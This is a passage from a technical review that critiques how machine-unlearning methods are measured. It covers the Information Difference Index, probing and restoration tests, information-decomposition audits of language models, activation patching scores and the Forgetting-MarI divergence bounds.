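Jeon and colleagues use only the last two blocks of ResNet-18, and the last three of larger networks, because the original and retrained models hardly differ in earlier blocks. According to the published version, the computation takes under five minutes for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

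The critic is built from the network's remaining blocks, so it becomes simpler towards the end of the network. At the last block only the linear layer is left, so the estimate there covers only what a linear probe could find. Jeon and colleagues observed that their estimates fall from block to block and attributed this to the network discarding information, but weaker critics would produce the same pattern.

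### Scores for unlearning methods

The table gives Jeon and colleagues' main results for one forgotten class of CIFAR-10 in ResNet-18. The last column instead covers five forgotten classes of ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, in the deeper network ResNet-50.

| Method | Test accuracy | Forgotten images flagged as training data | Index, CIFAR-10 | Index, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 95.64% | 10.64% | 0 | 0 |
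| Head distillation | 95.22% | 2.05% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SALUN | 95.42% | 0.01% | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labelling | 95.66% | 0.00% | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 95.12% | 0.17% | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.10% | 25.37% | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| COLA | 95.36% | 12.64% | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| SCRUB | 95.37% | 19.73% | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| CF-10 | 94.95% | 11.61% | −0.060 | 0.608 |
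| EU-10 | 93.61% | 15.24% | −0.349 | −0.051 |

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training steps on the forget set. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. EU-10 resets the last ten layers and retrains them on the retain set, while CF-10 continues training those layers without resetting them.

After SALUN or random labelling, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified nearly every forgotten image, but the forgotten class was still almost as easy to find as in the original model. The two kinds of test also gave different results on ImageNet for CF-5, a method that adjusts only the last five layers. The membership attack flagged 10.21% of the forgotten images, close to the retrained model's 9.41%, but the index was 0.701.

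COLA, short for "collapse and align", is Jeon and colleagues' own method. The first stage trains the layers before the head to pull retained images of the same class into tight clusters, which should draw the forgotten images into those clusters too. The second stage trains the whole network on the retain set. COLA doesn't use the forget set, and it took about five minutes on CIFAR-10. Its index stayed between −0.07 and 0.05 in every test of forgetting whole classes, across three datasets and three kinds of network.

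This consistency is impressive, but the same researchers designed COLA and the index, and both concern how distinguishable the forgotten class is in the late layers. The test with new heads is more independent, and it found that a new head on COLA's layers recovered about as little accuracy as one on the retrained model's layers.

Other methods' scores varied widely between settings. Jeon and colleagues report that SCRUB scored −0.056 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 0.907 on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer (another type of image network), and −0.846 on ImageNet with a vision transformer. A good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how the same method will do on another model.

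When the forget set is a random sample from every class, "forget" and "retain" images look alike, so Jeon and colleagues replace those labels with the images' true classes and use only the forgotten images. Their reasoning is that the original model learned to connect these particular images with their classes. But a model retrained without them still classified 96% correctly, against 100% for the original, so the index scales its results by what is probably a small difference. Fine-tuning on the retain set scored −0.069 in this test, and SALUN scored 0.861.

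### What a score of zero means

An IDI of 0 indicates at most that a model has as much information about the forget set as the retrained model, which is far from zero, although Jeon and colleagues write that it "indicates complete removal of forget-set information". In their plots for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all the estimates lie between roughly 0.30 and 0.45, so the retrained model had at least about two-thirds as much information as the original. Even in the retrained model, an attack that reads internal activations correctly identified 94.89% of forgotten images.

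If mutual information were computed exactly, the index would be zero divided by zero, because deterministic layers that map different photographs to different outputs give all three models the same mutual information with the label. In practice, the index compares how easily a particular kind of critic can find the class, which is closer to usable information.

A network with random weights had an Information Difference Index of −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100. Jeon and colleagues regard these scores as correct because an untrained network has learned nothing from the forget set. But the low scores probably mean that the class is harder to find, not that information about the class is missing.

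Even as a comparison with retraining, a score of zero can be wrong. Each estimate is meant to be a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds may be too high or too low. In the example with two blocks, suppose the critic underestimates the information in each block of the unlearned model by 0.02 bits but is exact for the original and retrained models. The unlearned model's sum falls from 0.76 to 0.72, and its index falls from 0.4 to 0. The total error of 0.04 bits is small compared with the estimates but large compared with the gap of 0.10 between the original and retrained models.

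Adding up the blocks can also hide a leak. If the unlearned model had 0.42 bits in the second-last block and 0.30 in the last, its sum would again be 0.72 and its index 0. But the second-last block would reveal as much as the original model's does, and an attacker with the weights could read that block. Reporting each block separately would avoid this.

The scores vary little between runs. Over five trials on CIFAR-10, COLA's index had a standard deviation of 0.006. This shows the procedure is repeatable, but the critic could still be too weak.

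Jeon and colleagues' results include apparent counterexamples. SCRUB and CF-10 both scored slightly below zero on CIFAR-10, which should mean they removed more information than retraining does. But the attack on internal activations succeeded on 99.43% of forgotten images for SCRUB and 97.99% for CF-10, compared with 94.89% for the retrained model. A second attack, based on gradients, gave the same ordering. At least one type of attacker could therefore identify forgotten images more easily in these two models than in the retrained one.

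The meaning of zero also depends on which model serves as the reference. Developers usually have no retrained model, since avoiding retraining is the purpose of unlearning, so Jeon and colleagues allow any reasonable unlearned model in its place. If the new reference scored s on the original scale, every other score x becomes

(x − s) / (1 − s).

With EU-10 as the reference, for example, COLA's score rises from 0.010 to (0.010 + 0.349) / (1 + 0.349) = 0.266, so the same model now appears to retain more than a quarter of the removable information. Changing the reference can also lower a score. On CIFAR-100, a method called EU-5 scored 0.064 against the retrained model, which suggests a small remainder, but −0.245 against a fine-tuned one, which suggests over-removal.

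Jeon and colleagues answer that the index is still useful for comparison. The formula implies that changing the reference preserves the order of the methods as long as s is below 1. They add that the index agrees with the accuracy recovered by new heads and gave steadier results than attacks on internal activations. On CIFAR-100, those attacks succeeded about 53% of the time on the original, retrained and random networks. They warn against using the index alone, because a low score can come from damage to the whole model. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, EU-10 scored −2.662 but lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy on the retained training data.

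This is a reasonable defence of using the index to rank methods and catch superficial ones such as head distillation. But a ranking can't show that the best method is good enough, and where the index and the new heads give the same result, the accuracy those heads recover is more direct evidence.

### Other tests of the same methods

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that changing the last layer is enough to make a model appear to forget. They ran several published methods on CIFAR-10 twice, once on the whole network and once on the last layer alone. With random labelling, accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% either way, and accuracy on the other classes was slightly higher when only the last layer changed.

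They explain this with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The representations of each class gather around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards it. Gao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly turned the forgotten class's weights away from this average and left its representations clustered. After random labelling, assigning each image to the class with the nearest average still identified 80% of the forgotten class's images.

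Gao and colleagues also trained linear probes on the full dataset, including the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, the probes recognised 92.5% of that class after random labelling and 92.6% after SALUN, close to the 94.0% in the original model. This agrees with the high index scores for both methods. But the probe also recognised 77.4% in the retrained model, far above the 41% that Jeon and colleagues reported with a fiftieth of the training data. When the target was one class of CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 85.2% of it in the retrained model, more than the 75.0% in the original. Gao and colleagues attribute such results to features learned from other classes, which transfer to new ones.

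They therefore suggest that unlearning could aim to remove more than retraining does. They propose fixing the last layer's weights for each class at that class's average representation, so that a method can't succeed just by turning the weights away. This change lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 31.2% after UNSIR, a method that damages the relevant weights with noise and then repairs the model. Accuracy on the other classes stayed near 92%. Other methods did worse. After random labelling, the probe's accuracy was still 85.7%, higher than for the retrained model, which contradicts the researchers' claim that their versions consistently do better than retraining. Removing more than retraining does could be useful for hazardous knowledge, but it would count as a failure under Jeon and colleagues' definition of strong unlearning.

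In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the forgotten class by changing a model's internal activity. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a large general image collection and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation into many features of which only a few are active at once, to find 20 features tied to the class "bird". Switching these off in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and barely affected other classes.

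For each bird image, they then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original, overshooting tenfold, and checked whether the model again classified the image as a bird. It did for 100% of images after random labelling, up to 96% after SALUN, and none after EU-K, which resets the last layers. The retrained model started from the same general-purpose network and had never trained on CIFAR-10's bird images, yet the procedure made it classify 95.7% to 99.6% of them as birds, depending on the layer.

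Jang and colleagues conclude that useful features from the general training survive retraining. This is plausible, and it matters to anyone who wants the knowledge itself removed. But the result also shows that the test can't isolate the influence of the forget set, because a model without that influence fails it. And because the procedure supplies information from the original model, a restored answer shows that later layers respond to the old features, not that the unlearned model still produces them.

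Yong and colleagues, who found that the internal geometry of SCRUB's model differed from that of ten retrained models, also trained linear probes. On CIFAR-10, the probe recognised 46.0% of the forgotten class in SCRUB's model, almost the same as the 45.1% in a retrained one. The geometric mismatch was mainly in the retained classes. SCRUB had shifted the forgotten class's average representation in nearly the same direction as retraining, but had shifted those of the retained classes in a partly opposite direction. A model can therefore match a retrained one on the forgotten class and still be distinguishable from it.

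They also measured how quickly models relearned the forgotten class from five of its images. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90% accuracy on that class, after 44 to 48 passes through the images. Models treated with SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, took only 25 to 35 passes and kept about 80% accuracy on the retained classes, so the method had left something that made relearning easier. Models treated with SCRUB took four or five passes, but their accuracy on the retained classes fell to 0%, so they may have been giving the same answer to almost every image. Models treated with Amnesiac never recovered, although a linear probe could still recognise 74.7% of the forgotten class.

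The next table compares results for one forgotten class of CIFAR-10. The first three columns of results are for ResNet-18. The last is for the vision transformer and shows the highest restored accuracy among the three layers tested. The studies used different training settings, so results can be compared directly only within a column.

| Model or method | Jeon and colleagues: index | Yong and colleagues: linear probe | Gao and colleagues: linear probe | Jang and colleagues: restored accuracy |
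|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 45.1% | 77.4% | 99.6% |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 46.0% | 74.8% | 100% |
| SALUN | 0.936 | Not tested | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | Not tested | 92.5% | 100% |
| Bad-T | 1.014 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.6% |
| EU-10 or EU-K | −0.349 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The index and the probes give largely similar results. By both measures, SCRUB is near the retrained model, and SALUN and random labelling are near the original model. This supports the view that the index measures how easily a probe can find the class.

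Bad-T produced opposite results. Its index was about 1, including 0.997 on a vision transformer, but Jang and colleagues' restoration procedure recovered almost nothing. This may be because Bad-T changed how later layers respond to the old features without making the class hard to recognise. A newly trained critic can learn to use whatever pattern remains, while the restoration procedure relies on the unlearned model's existing layers. If this explanation is correct, a failed restoration is weak evidence of deletion.

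The same caution applies to resetting layers, which Jang and colleagues describe as effective deletion. The method leaves all layers before the reset ones unchanged, so anyone with the weights could train new layers on top of them. Neither the restoration test nor an index based on the last few blocks measures what information those earlier layers still contain.

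## Auditing language models by splitting information into removed and retained parts

A language model, like an image classifier, can pass output tests because only its last step has changed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. In the last step, a matrix turns the final representation into a score for every possible next token, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. If moving the representation in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities stay the same. Information stored along that direction doesn't affect the output, but anyone who can read the representation can still recover it.

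In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) audit a model's representations. They compare the model before and after unlearning to see how much of the original model's information about the forget set the unlearned model still shares. They call this shared information "residual knowledge" and the information found only in the original model "unlearned knowledge".

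### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The audit uses partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources provide about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) gives a simple example of redundancy, in which either source alone identifies a random bit, so both provide the same 1 bit. If only one source identified the bit, that information would be unique to it. The information is synergistic if, for example, a coin toss determines whether to flip a secret bit, because only the resulting bit and the toss together reveal the secret.

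Let Y be the forget-set label, B the original model's representation of an input and U the unlearned model's representation of the same input. The decomposition is

I(Y;B,U) = unique to B + unique to U + redundant + synergistic,

I(Y;B) = unique to B + redundant,

I(Y;U) = unique to U + redundant.

Unlearned knowledge is the part unique to B, and residual knowledge is the redundant part.

Leaving out the information unique to U makes sense when the label separates forget questions from retain questions. A model that has forgotten some authors but not others may respond differently to the two groups. That difference could make the label easier to predict after successful forgetting, so I(Y;U) alone would be a poor measure of failure. But an attacker who reads the unlearned model can use everything in I(Y;U), including the unique part, so zero residual knowledge doesn't mean that the model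 reveals nothing about the label.

Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for four unknown parts, so one part needs a separate definition. A strict definition of redundancy is the information about the target in the most informative variable that can be computed exactly from either source alone. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) points out that this is usually zero, even when both sources clearly share information about the target. In an example from *Redundant Information Neural Estimation* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2021), one source always gives the right answer and the other is very occasionally wrong. The strict definition gives 0 bits of redundancy, and a looser one gives 0.99.

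For language models, an exact calculation would have the opposite problem of finding residual knowledge even in a retrained model. If different prompts always produce different representations, as Nikolaou and colleagues found, all the information about a label that the prompt determines is redundant. Residual knowledge would then be a full bit for any balanced binary label. Any useful result therefore depends on limiting what the probes can read.

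### Training two probes to agree

Goel and colleagues use an estimator that Kleinman and colleagues designed, called RINE. It trains one probe on each model's representations. In the audit, both are linear probes on the final layer, and each outputs a probability that the input belongs to the forget set. Training minimises

½ × (loss of probe 1) + ½ × (loss of probe 2) + β × (average disagreement),

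where each loss is the average of −log of the probability given to the correct label, and disagreement is the sum of the absolute differences between the two probes' probabilities. Redundant information is the label's entropy minus the average of the two losses. A large β forces the probes to agree on every input, so they can use only what both representations make available. This is a form of usable information, and another family of probes could give a different answer.

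The estimated redundancy depends heavily on the choice of β. Suppose the original model's representation always identifies a balanced label, and the unlearned model's representation points to the wrong label in 2% of cases. The second representation alone carries 0.86 bits about the label. Kleinman and colleagues used β = 50 in most of their experiments. With that value and losses in nats, the penalty for disagreeing in those 2% of cases outweighs the benefit of being right in the rest. The formula is therefore minimized when both probes always give a probability of 50%, which makes the estimated redundancy zero.

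If β is too small, the estimate is too high instead. With no penalty for disagreement, a perfect probe on the original model and a useless one on the unlearned model have an average loss of half a bit, so the formula gives half a bit of shared information when there is none. Kleinman and colleagues also warn that starting with a high β can make training settle on a constant output, so they raise it gradually. The appendix to Goel and colleagues' paper explains β but gives no value for it.

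### Results on TOFU and MUSE

Goel and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (9 billion) and Qwen (7 billion). TOFU is a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, some of whom the model must forget. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO trains the model to treat the answers it must forget as ones users rejected, and SimNPO is a simpler version. "Forget quality" is an existing score for how closely an unlearned model matches one trained only on the retain set.

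| Method | Forget quality, Llama | Unlearned knowledge, Llama (bits) | Residual knowledge, Llama (bits) | Residual, Gemma | Residual, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
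| Retrained model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Smaller versions of Llama and Gemma gave the same order, with RMU at 0.08 and 0.09 bits.

Goel and colleagues conclude that forget quality can overstate how well a method worked. For Llama, however, forget quality and residual knowledge rank the methods almost identically, and gradient ascent is last on both. The two measures conflict most clearly on Gemma, where RMU has the least residual knowledge but a forget quality of only 0.56, compared with 0.73 for NPO.

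They regard the retrained model's near-zero result as confirmation that the measure works, but the result is surprising. In the usual TOFU set-up, the original model trains on both the forget and the retain questions, so a probe can't separate them by familiarity alone. It could learn which authors belong to which group, since many questions name the author, but those names are also in the retrained model's input, so a probe on either model should be able to find the same information. Perhaps the two probes disagreed on a few inputs, and the penalty pushed the estimate towards zero. Reporting how well each probe does without the penalty would help settle this.

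The MUSE benchmark uses news articles and books, whereas TOFU uses short questions about invented people. All 15 residual figures on MUSE differ from the matching TOFU figure by exactly 0.01 bits. Such close agreement is remarkable for such different texts, and an independent replication would be valuable.

Goel and colleagues ran two published attacks to test whether residual knowledge predicts successful recovery. One trains the unlearned model further on a small set of harmless examples. The other removes a direction linked to refusal from the model's activations while it runs.

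| Model | Further training: residual knowledge | Further training: membership attack | Removing a direction: residual knowledge | Removing a direction: membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The table's caption calls these figures correlations with attack success, but the text calls them regression coefficients. If they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for 20% to 50% of the variation in attack success, which in every case is more than the membership inference attack accounts for. This makes the audit a useful warning sign, but a correlation doesn't identify a level of residual knowledge below which attacks fail.

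Goel and colleagues also use the probes to decide when a model should decline to answer. If the probes on the original and unlearned models give forget probabilities p₁ and p₂, the risk score is

½(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|).

One question about a forgotten author had probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85, for a score of 0.82. Another had 0.95 and 0.17, for a score of 0.12, which Goel and colleagues count as successful forgetting. Declining to answer high-scoring questions raised forget quality for Llama unlearned with RMU from 0.72 to 0.83, while general usefulness fell from 0.51 to 0.49. Like residual knowledge, the score can be low even when the unlearned model alone clearly marks a question as one from the forget set. For example, probabilities of 0.20 and 0.95, the second from the unlearned model, would give a score of only 0.14.

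### Totals that should match

The decomposition allows a simple check. Unlearned knowledge plus residual knowledge equals I(Y;B), which depends on the original model and the test inputs but not on the unlearning method. Each column below should therefore contain the same number five times:

| Method | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
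| NPO | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SimNPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The totals instead rise from gradient ascent to RMU in all three models. Random error is unlikely to produce the same pattern three times, and the MUSE totals show nearly the same pattern. The paper's appendix repeats the equation but doesn't explain the differences.

The reason may be harmless. Goel and colleagues may have estimated unlearned knowledge as the information that B adds once U is known, which would include synergy, and synergy can vary between methods. Or they may have estimated the two parts with separately trained probes, whose errors need not cancel. Either way, the published numbers can't all be exact values of the quantities in the equations.

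The mismatch is large enough to affect how individual scores should be interpreted. Suppose the true I(Y;B) for Llama is 0.89 bits, the highest total. If the unlearned knowledge of 0.22 bits after gradient ascent is correct, the residual knowledge must be 0.67 bits, not the reported 0.41. If 0.41 is correct, gradient ascent removed 0.48 bits, more than twice the reported amount. The ranking could stay the same after such a correction, but a pass mark set in bits would be unreliable.

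Goel and colleagues use the standard form of Fano's inequality to convert bits into a limit on an attacker's accuracy, but this form gives no limit when the label is binary. The binary form that Scarlett and Cevher recommend would limit accuracy to 85.8% at 0.41 bits, 66.5% at 0.08 bits and 52.6% at 0.002 bits. These limits would hold only if the bit values were upper bounds on I(Y;U), but the audit estimates only the redundant part of that information.

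### Failing a model and passing one

Goel and colleagues suggest that zero residual knowledge could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning". But they list as limitations that their estimator gives a lower bound and that they can't provide certified guarantees. They argue that a lower bound is a strength because an audit is mainly meant to detect risk, and a high score is enough to fail a model.

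That argument is sound if the estimate is a genuine lower bound. If a model reveals at least 0.41 bits about a balanced binary label, some attack can guess the label correctly at least 70.5% of the time, because the best guesser's error rate can't exceed half the remaining uncertainty in bits. A stronger probe could only find more information. The evaluator still has to score the probes on fresh data, allow for sampling error and confirm that they agree.

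A low score doesn't show that the model has forgotten the information, because the score is only a lower bound. "At least 0.08 bits" is true even of a model that reveals the whole label. An evaluator who knows I(Y;B) and subtracts a residual that is too low will also overestimate unlearned knowledge, the amount of information the method removed.

Other audits have the same limit. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses membership inference attacks to calculate lower bounds on ε, the tolerance in the formal definition of approximate unlearning. If the bound is above the ε that a developer promised, the method fails to meet that guarantee, but a bound below the promised ε is no evidence that the method meets it.

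Goel and colleagues cite *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) for their claim about lower bounds. That paper covers a single probe, not two probes forced to agree, and its experiments give reason to distrust low estimates from linear probes. Choi and colleagues tested how much the layers of a 24-layer speech model revealed about spoken words and phonemes. Linear probes always gave lower estimates than fine-tuning all the later layers. For words, the linear estimate peaked in the middle of the network and then fell, while fine-tuning showed that the earlier layers held information the linear probes had missed. An audit that uses linear probes only on the final layer could also miss such information.

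Choi and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in a linear probe's estimate of mutual information. If a straight boundary completely separates two equally common classes, with a margin of d on the probe's scoring scale, the probe can estimate the mutual information to within e^(−d) nats. With a margin of 3, the error is at most about 0.05 nats (0.07 bits). But the theorem applies only when the label is perfectly readable, meaning that forgetting has failed, so an auditor cannot use it to confirm that little information remains.

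Goel and colleagues' probes also test for the forget-set label rather than the forgotten facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested for the facts directly. At each layer, they trained a new output step on 80% of the forget-set questions, then checked whether it could generate answers to the rest. On TOFU, these probes recovered more from the hidden layers than appeared in the model's answers for almost every method they tested, including RMU. On MUSE, the probes recovered much more of the news articles' wording than the models' near-zero output scores suggested. For example, one question asked in which year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, though a single correct year could be a lucky guess.

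### Patching one model's activity into another

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) measures unlearning without estimating mutual information. Its Unlearning Depth Score measures whether the original model can still produce a forgotten answer using the unlearned model's internal activity. The score runs from 0, for intact knowledge, to 1, for knowledge erased to the level of a retrained model.

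The calculation takes one forgotten fact at a time:

1. Give the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to each token of the key phrase, such as an author's birthplace.
2. At one layer, replace the original model's representations at the positions where it predicts those tokens with the retrained model's representations. Let the remaining layers run, and record the average fall in log-probability, D₁.
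3. Repeat this for every layer, and keep only layers where D₁ is above 0.05, which corresponds to a fall of about 5% in the probability of a token.
4. Do the same with the unlearned model's representations to get D₂.
5. For each layer, calculate D₂/D₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Average these ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger D₁.

If unlearning erased the fact, the unlearned model's representations should disrupt the answer as much as the retrained model's do. If the fact is intact, they should barely disrupt it. Lee and colleagues give figures for one model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, "historical fiction":

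| Layer | D₁ | D₂ | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The overall score was 0.209, so most of the fact was still usable. The logit lens, a simpler method that applies the original model's output step directly to each hidden layer, gave 0.801 and indicated complete erasure at layers 7 to 13. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in how the model encoded the fact. The original model's later layers could decode the new encoding, but its output step alone could not.

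One study compared 20 measures of forgetting on the TOFU benchmark, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. To test the measures' accuracy, the researchers trained 30 models with the forget set and 30 without it. The Unlearning Depth Score separated the two groups best: it ranked the two models correctly in 97.1% of pairs containing one from each group. The researchers also made 150 models by applying eight unlearning methods with various settings. When they compressed these models or briefly retrained them on the forget set, the Unlearning Depth Score was the most stable measure overall.

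Both this study and Goel and colleagues' audit tested four of the same methods on a Llama model of this size:

| Method | Residual knowledge (bits) | Unlearning Depth Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.24 | 0.515 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.619 |
| SimNPO | 0.18 | 0.739 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.667 |

The measures agree on the order of the first three, but RMU drops from clearly best to second. The two groups may have used different settings, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, RMU is designed to push representations of forget-set inputs towards a random target, which could disrupt linear probes without erasing the facts. Lee and colleagues suggest 0.77 as the threshold for counting a model as erased, and none of the four methods reaches it.

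A model can score above that threshold and still retain many facts. The score is an average over individual facts, so a model that had fully erased 77% of them and kept the rest intact would score 0.77. Of the 394 TOFU facts that Lee and colleagues could score, it would still retain about 90. Real models can score very unevenly across question types. One model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles.

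Like Jang and colleagues' restoration test, the Unlearning Depth Score relies on existing layers, in this case the original model's. It could therefore be high even when a newly trained probe would recover the fact. Damage to the representations can also raise the score. The ratio can't exceed 1, so excessive damage looks the same as perfect forgetting, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They advise checking the model's general abilities as well.

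Lee and colleagues argue that the score is stable enough for developers to skip repeating their evaluations after compression and retraining. Skipping them may be reasonable when choosing between methods, but if an attacker can download the model's weights, it would remove the test closest to what the attacker would do. Lee and colleagues also caution against treating the score as an absolute guarantee that the data are gone.

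## Unlearning methods that promise a bound on remaining information

An audit of a finished model can miss leftover information. Some researchers instead design the unlearning procedure so that a formula gives an upper limit on how much can remain. If the limit holds, no attack covered by the formula can recover more than that.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2020), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto add random noise to a classifier's weights, with more noise on weights that matter little to the retained data. They bound the divergence between the noisy weights and those of a model trained without the forget set. By the data-processing inequality, this also limits what anyone can learn about the forget set from the weights. If the forget set shifted one weight by Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²) nats, or 0.005 nats for a shift of 0.01 and noise of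 0.1. A million weights shifted by that much give 5,000 nats, which is too large to be a useful limit, and adding enough noise to lower it can ruin the model. For deep networks, they also had to approximate how the loss depends on the weights, so the bound is not exact.

### A penalty computed from the model's own probabilities

*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) limits what a language model's predictions reveal, not what its weights contain. It aims to remove "marginal information", meaning whatever the forget set adds to the retain set. Suppose a developer may use a *Washington Post* article but not a *New York Times* article about the same event. The model should lose the *Times* article's phrasing and keep the facts that both report. The paper's abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, describes "a verifiable notion of undetectability" and reports tests on models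 with up to 8 billion parameters. A University of California technology-transfer listing, *Method for Unlearning Content for Large Language Models*, advertises "provable guarantees".

The method repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on some retained texts and some forget texts. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability.
2. Average these probabilities over the retained texts to get a distribution r for each position, and over the forget texts to get u.
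3. Mix them as d = αr + (1 − α)u, where α is the retained texts' share of the total.
4. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between d and r at each position, and average over positions.
5. Adjust the weights to lower this average while keeping predictions on the retained texts close to the original model's.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions lie from their midpoint m = (d + r)/2:

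JSD(d, r) = ½ KL(d from m) + ½ KL(r from m),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It has an exact meaning as mutual information. If a fair coin chooses between d and r, and someone draws a token from the chosen distribution, the average divergence is the information that the token and its position carry about the coin. Call it I. The model supplies all the probabilities, so this needs no critic, and the value is exact for the chosen texts.

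The bound is limited in scope. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the first has an average probability of 50% in the retained texts and 70% in the forget texts. If α is 0.9, the mixture gives that token a probability of 52%, and the divergence is 0.0002 nats. Even if the two sets of texts had no likely tokens in common, the divergence could reach only 0.036 nats, because 90% of the mixture is retained text.

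Xu and colleagues use the binary form of Fano's inequality to derive a limit on detection from I. If I is 0.01 bits, someone who sees one token and its position can identify the source at most 55.9% of the time. But if an attacker collects 100 independent tokens at this level, the inequality no longer rules out perfect accuracy, and a standard approximation puts the best attacker's accuracy at about 88%.

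Averaging can also hide memorisation completely. Suppose the model has memorised two forget texts and gives a 100% probability to "red" as the next word in one and "blue" in the other. If it gives each word an average probability of 50% across the retained texts, then r and u are identical and the penalty is zero, even though the model can still reproduce both texts.

### What the perplexity theorem permits

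Many tests for copyrighted training data use perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. The main theorem in *Forgetting-MarI* concerns such tests. It takes one forget text and compares two scores, each an average of −ln(probability) over the text's tokens. For the first score, the model reads the forget text itself up to each token. For the second, it reads retained texts instead. The theorem states that

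gap between the scores ≤ 2√2 × √I / (γ(1 − α)),

where γ is the lowest probability that any of the text's tokens receives in either case.

The proof has three steps. First, the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities is at most 1/γ times the difference between the probabilities. Second, the difference between the probabilities is at most the total difference between u and r across the vocabulary, which is 1/(1 − α) times the total difference between d and r. Third, the Jensen-Shannon divergence limits the total difference between d and r.

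If γ is 0.001, α is 0.9 and I is 10⁻⁶ nats, the theorem permits a gap of about 28 nats per token. This bound is uninformative, because the gap can't exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, if no probability is below 0.001. A limit of 0.1 nats per token requires I to be about 10⁻¹¹ nats. The GPT-2 experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, whose rounding errors could easily be larger than that.

Some of this weakness comes from the proof and not from the quantity. If a token's probability differs by δ between d and r, and averages m, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at least δ²/(8m). Rare tokens have a small m, so changing their probabilities raises the divergence more than the proof assumes. With the same γ and α, this inequality gives much tighter limits:

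| I (nats) | Limit from the published theorem (nats per token) | Limit from the sharper inequality (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 28 | 0.87 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 | 0.089 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.28 | 0.0089 |

Even with a sharper proof, a small gap would be the wrong target. The gap is near zero only if the model predicts a text's next word about as well after reading unrelated texts as after reading the text itself, and no useful language model does this. A model retrained without the forget text would still predict "States" after "United", so it would have a large gap too. For a single text, a working model can't have an I anywhere near the values in the table. Averaging over many texts can lower I, but the theorem then limits only the averaged predictions, and these can match even when the model has memorised every text.

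In most of their experiments, Xu and colleagues also average over positions before computing the divergence. They do this because forget and retained texts rarely line up word for word, which makes the penalty for each position noisy. By the data-processing inequality, this pooled value cannot exceed the original, since pooling discards the position. Suppose the model predicts "red" at the first position and "blue" at the second for forget texts, and the reverse for retained texts. The pooled value is zero, although the prediction at either position would reveal which set a text came from.

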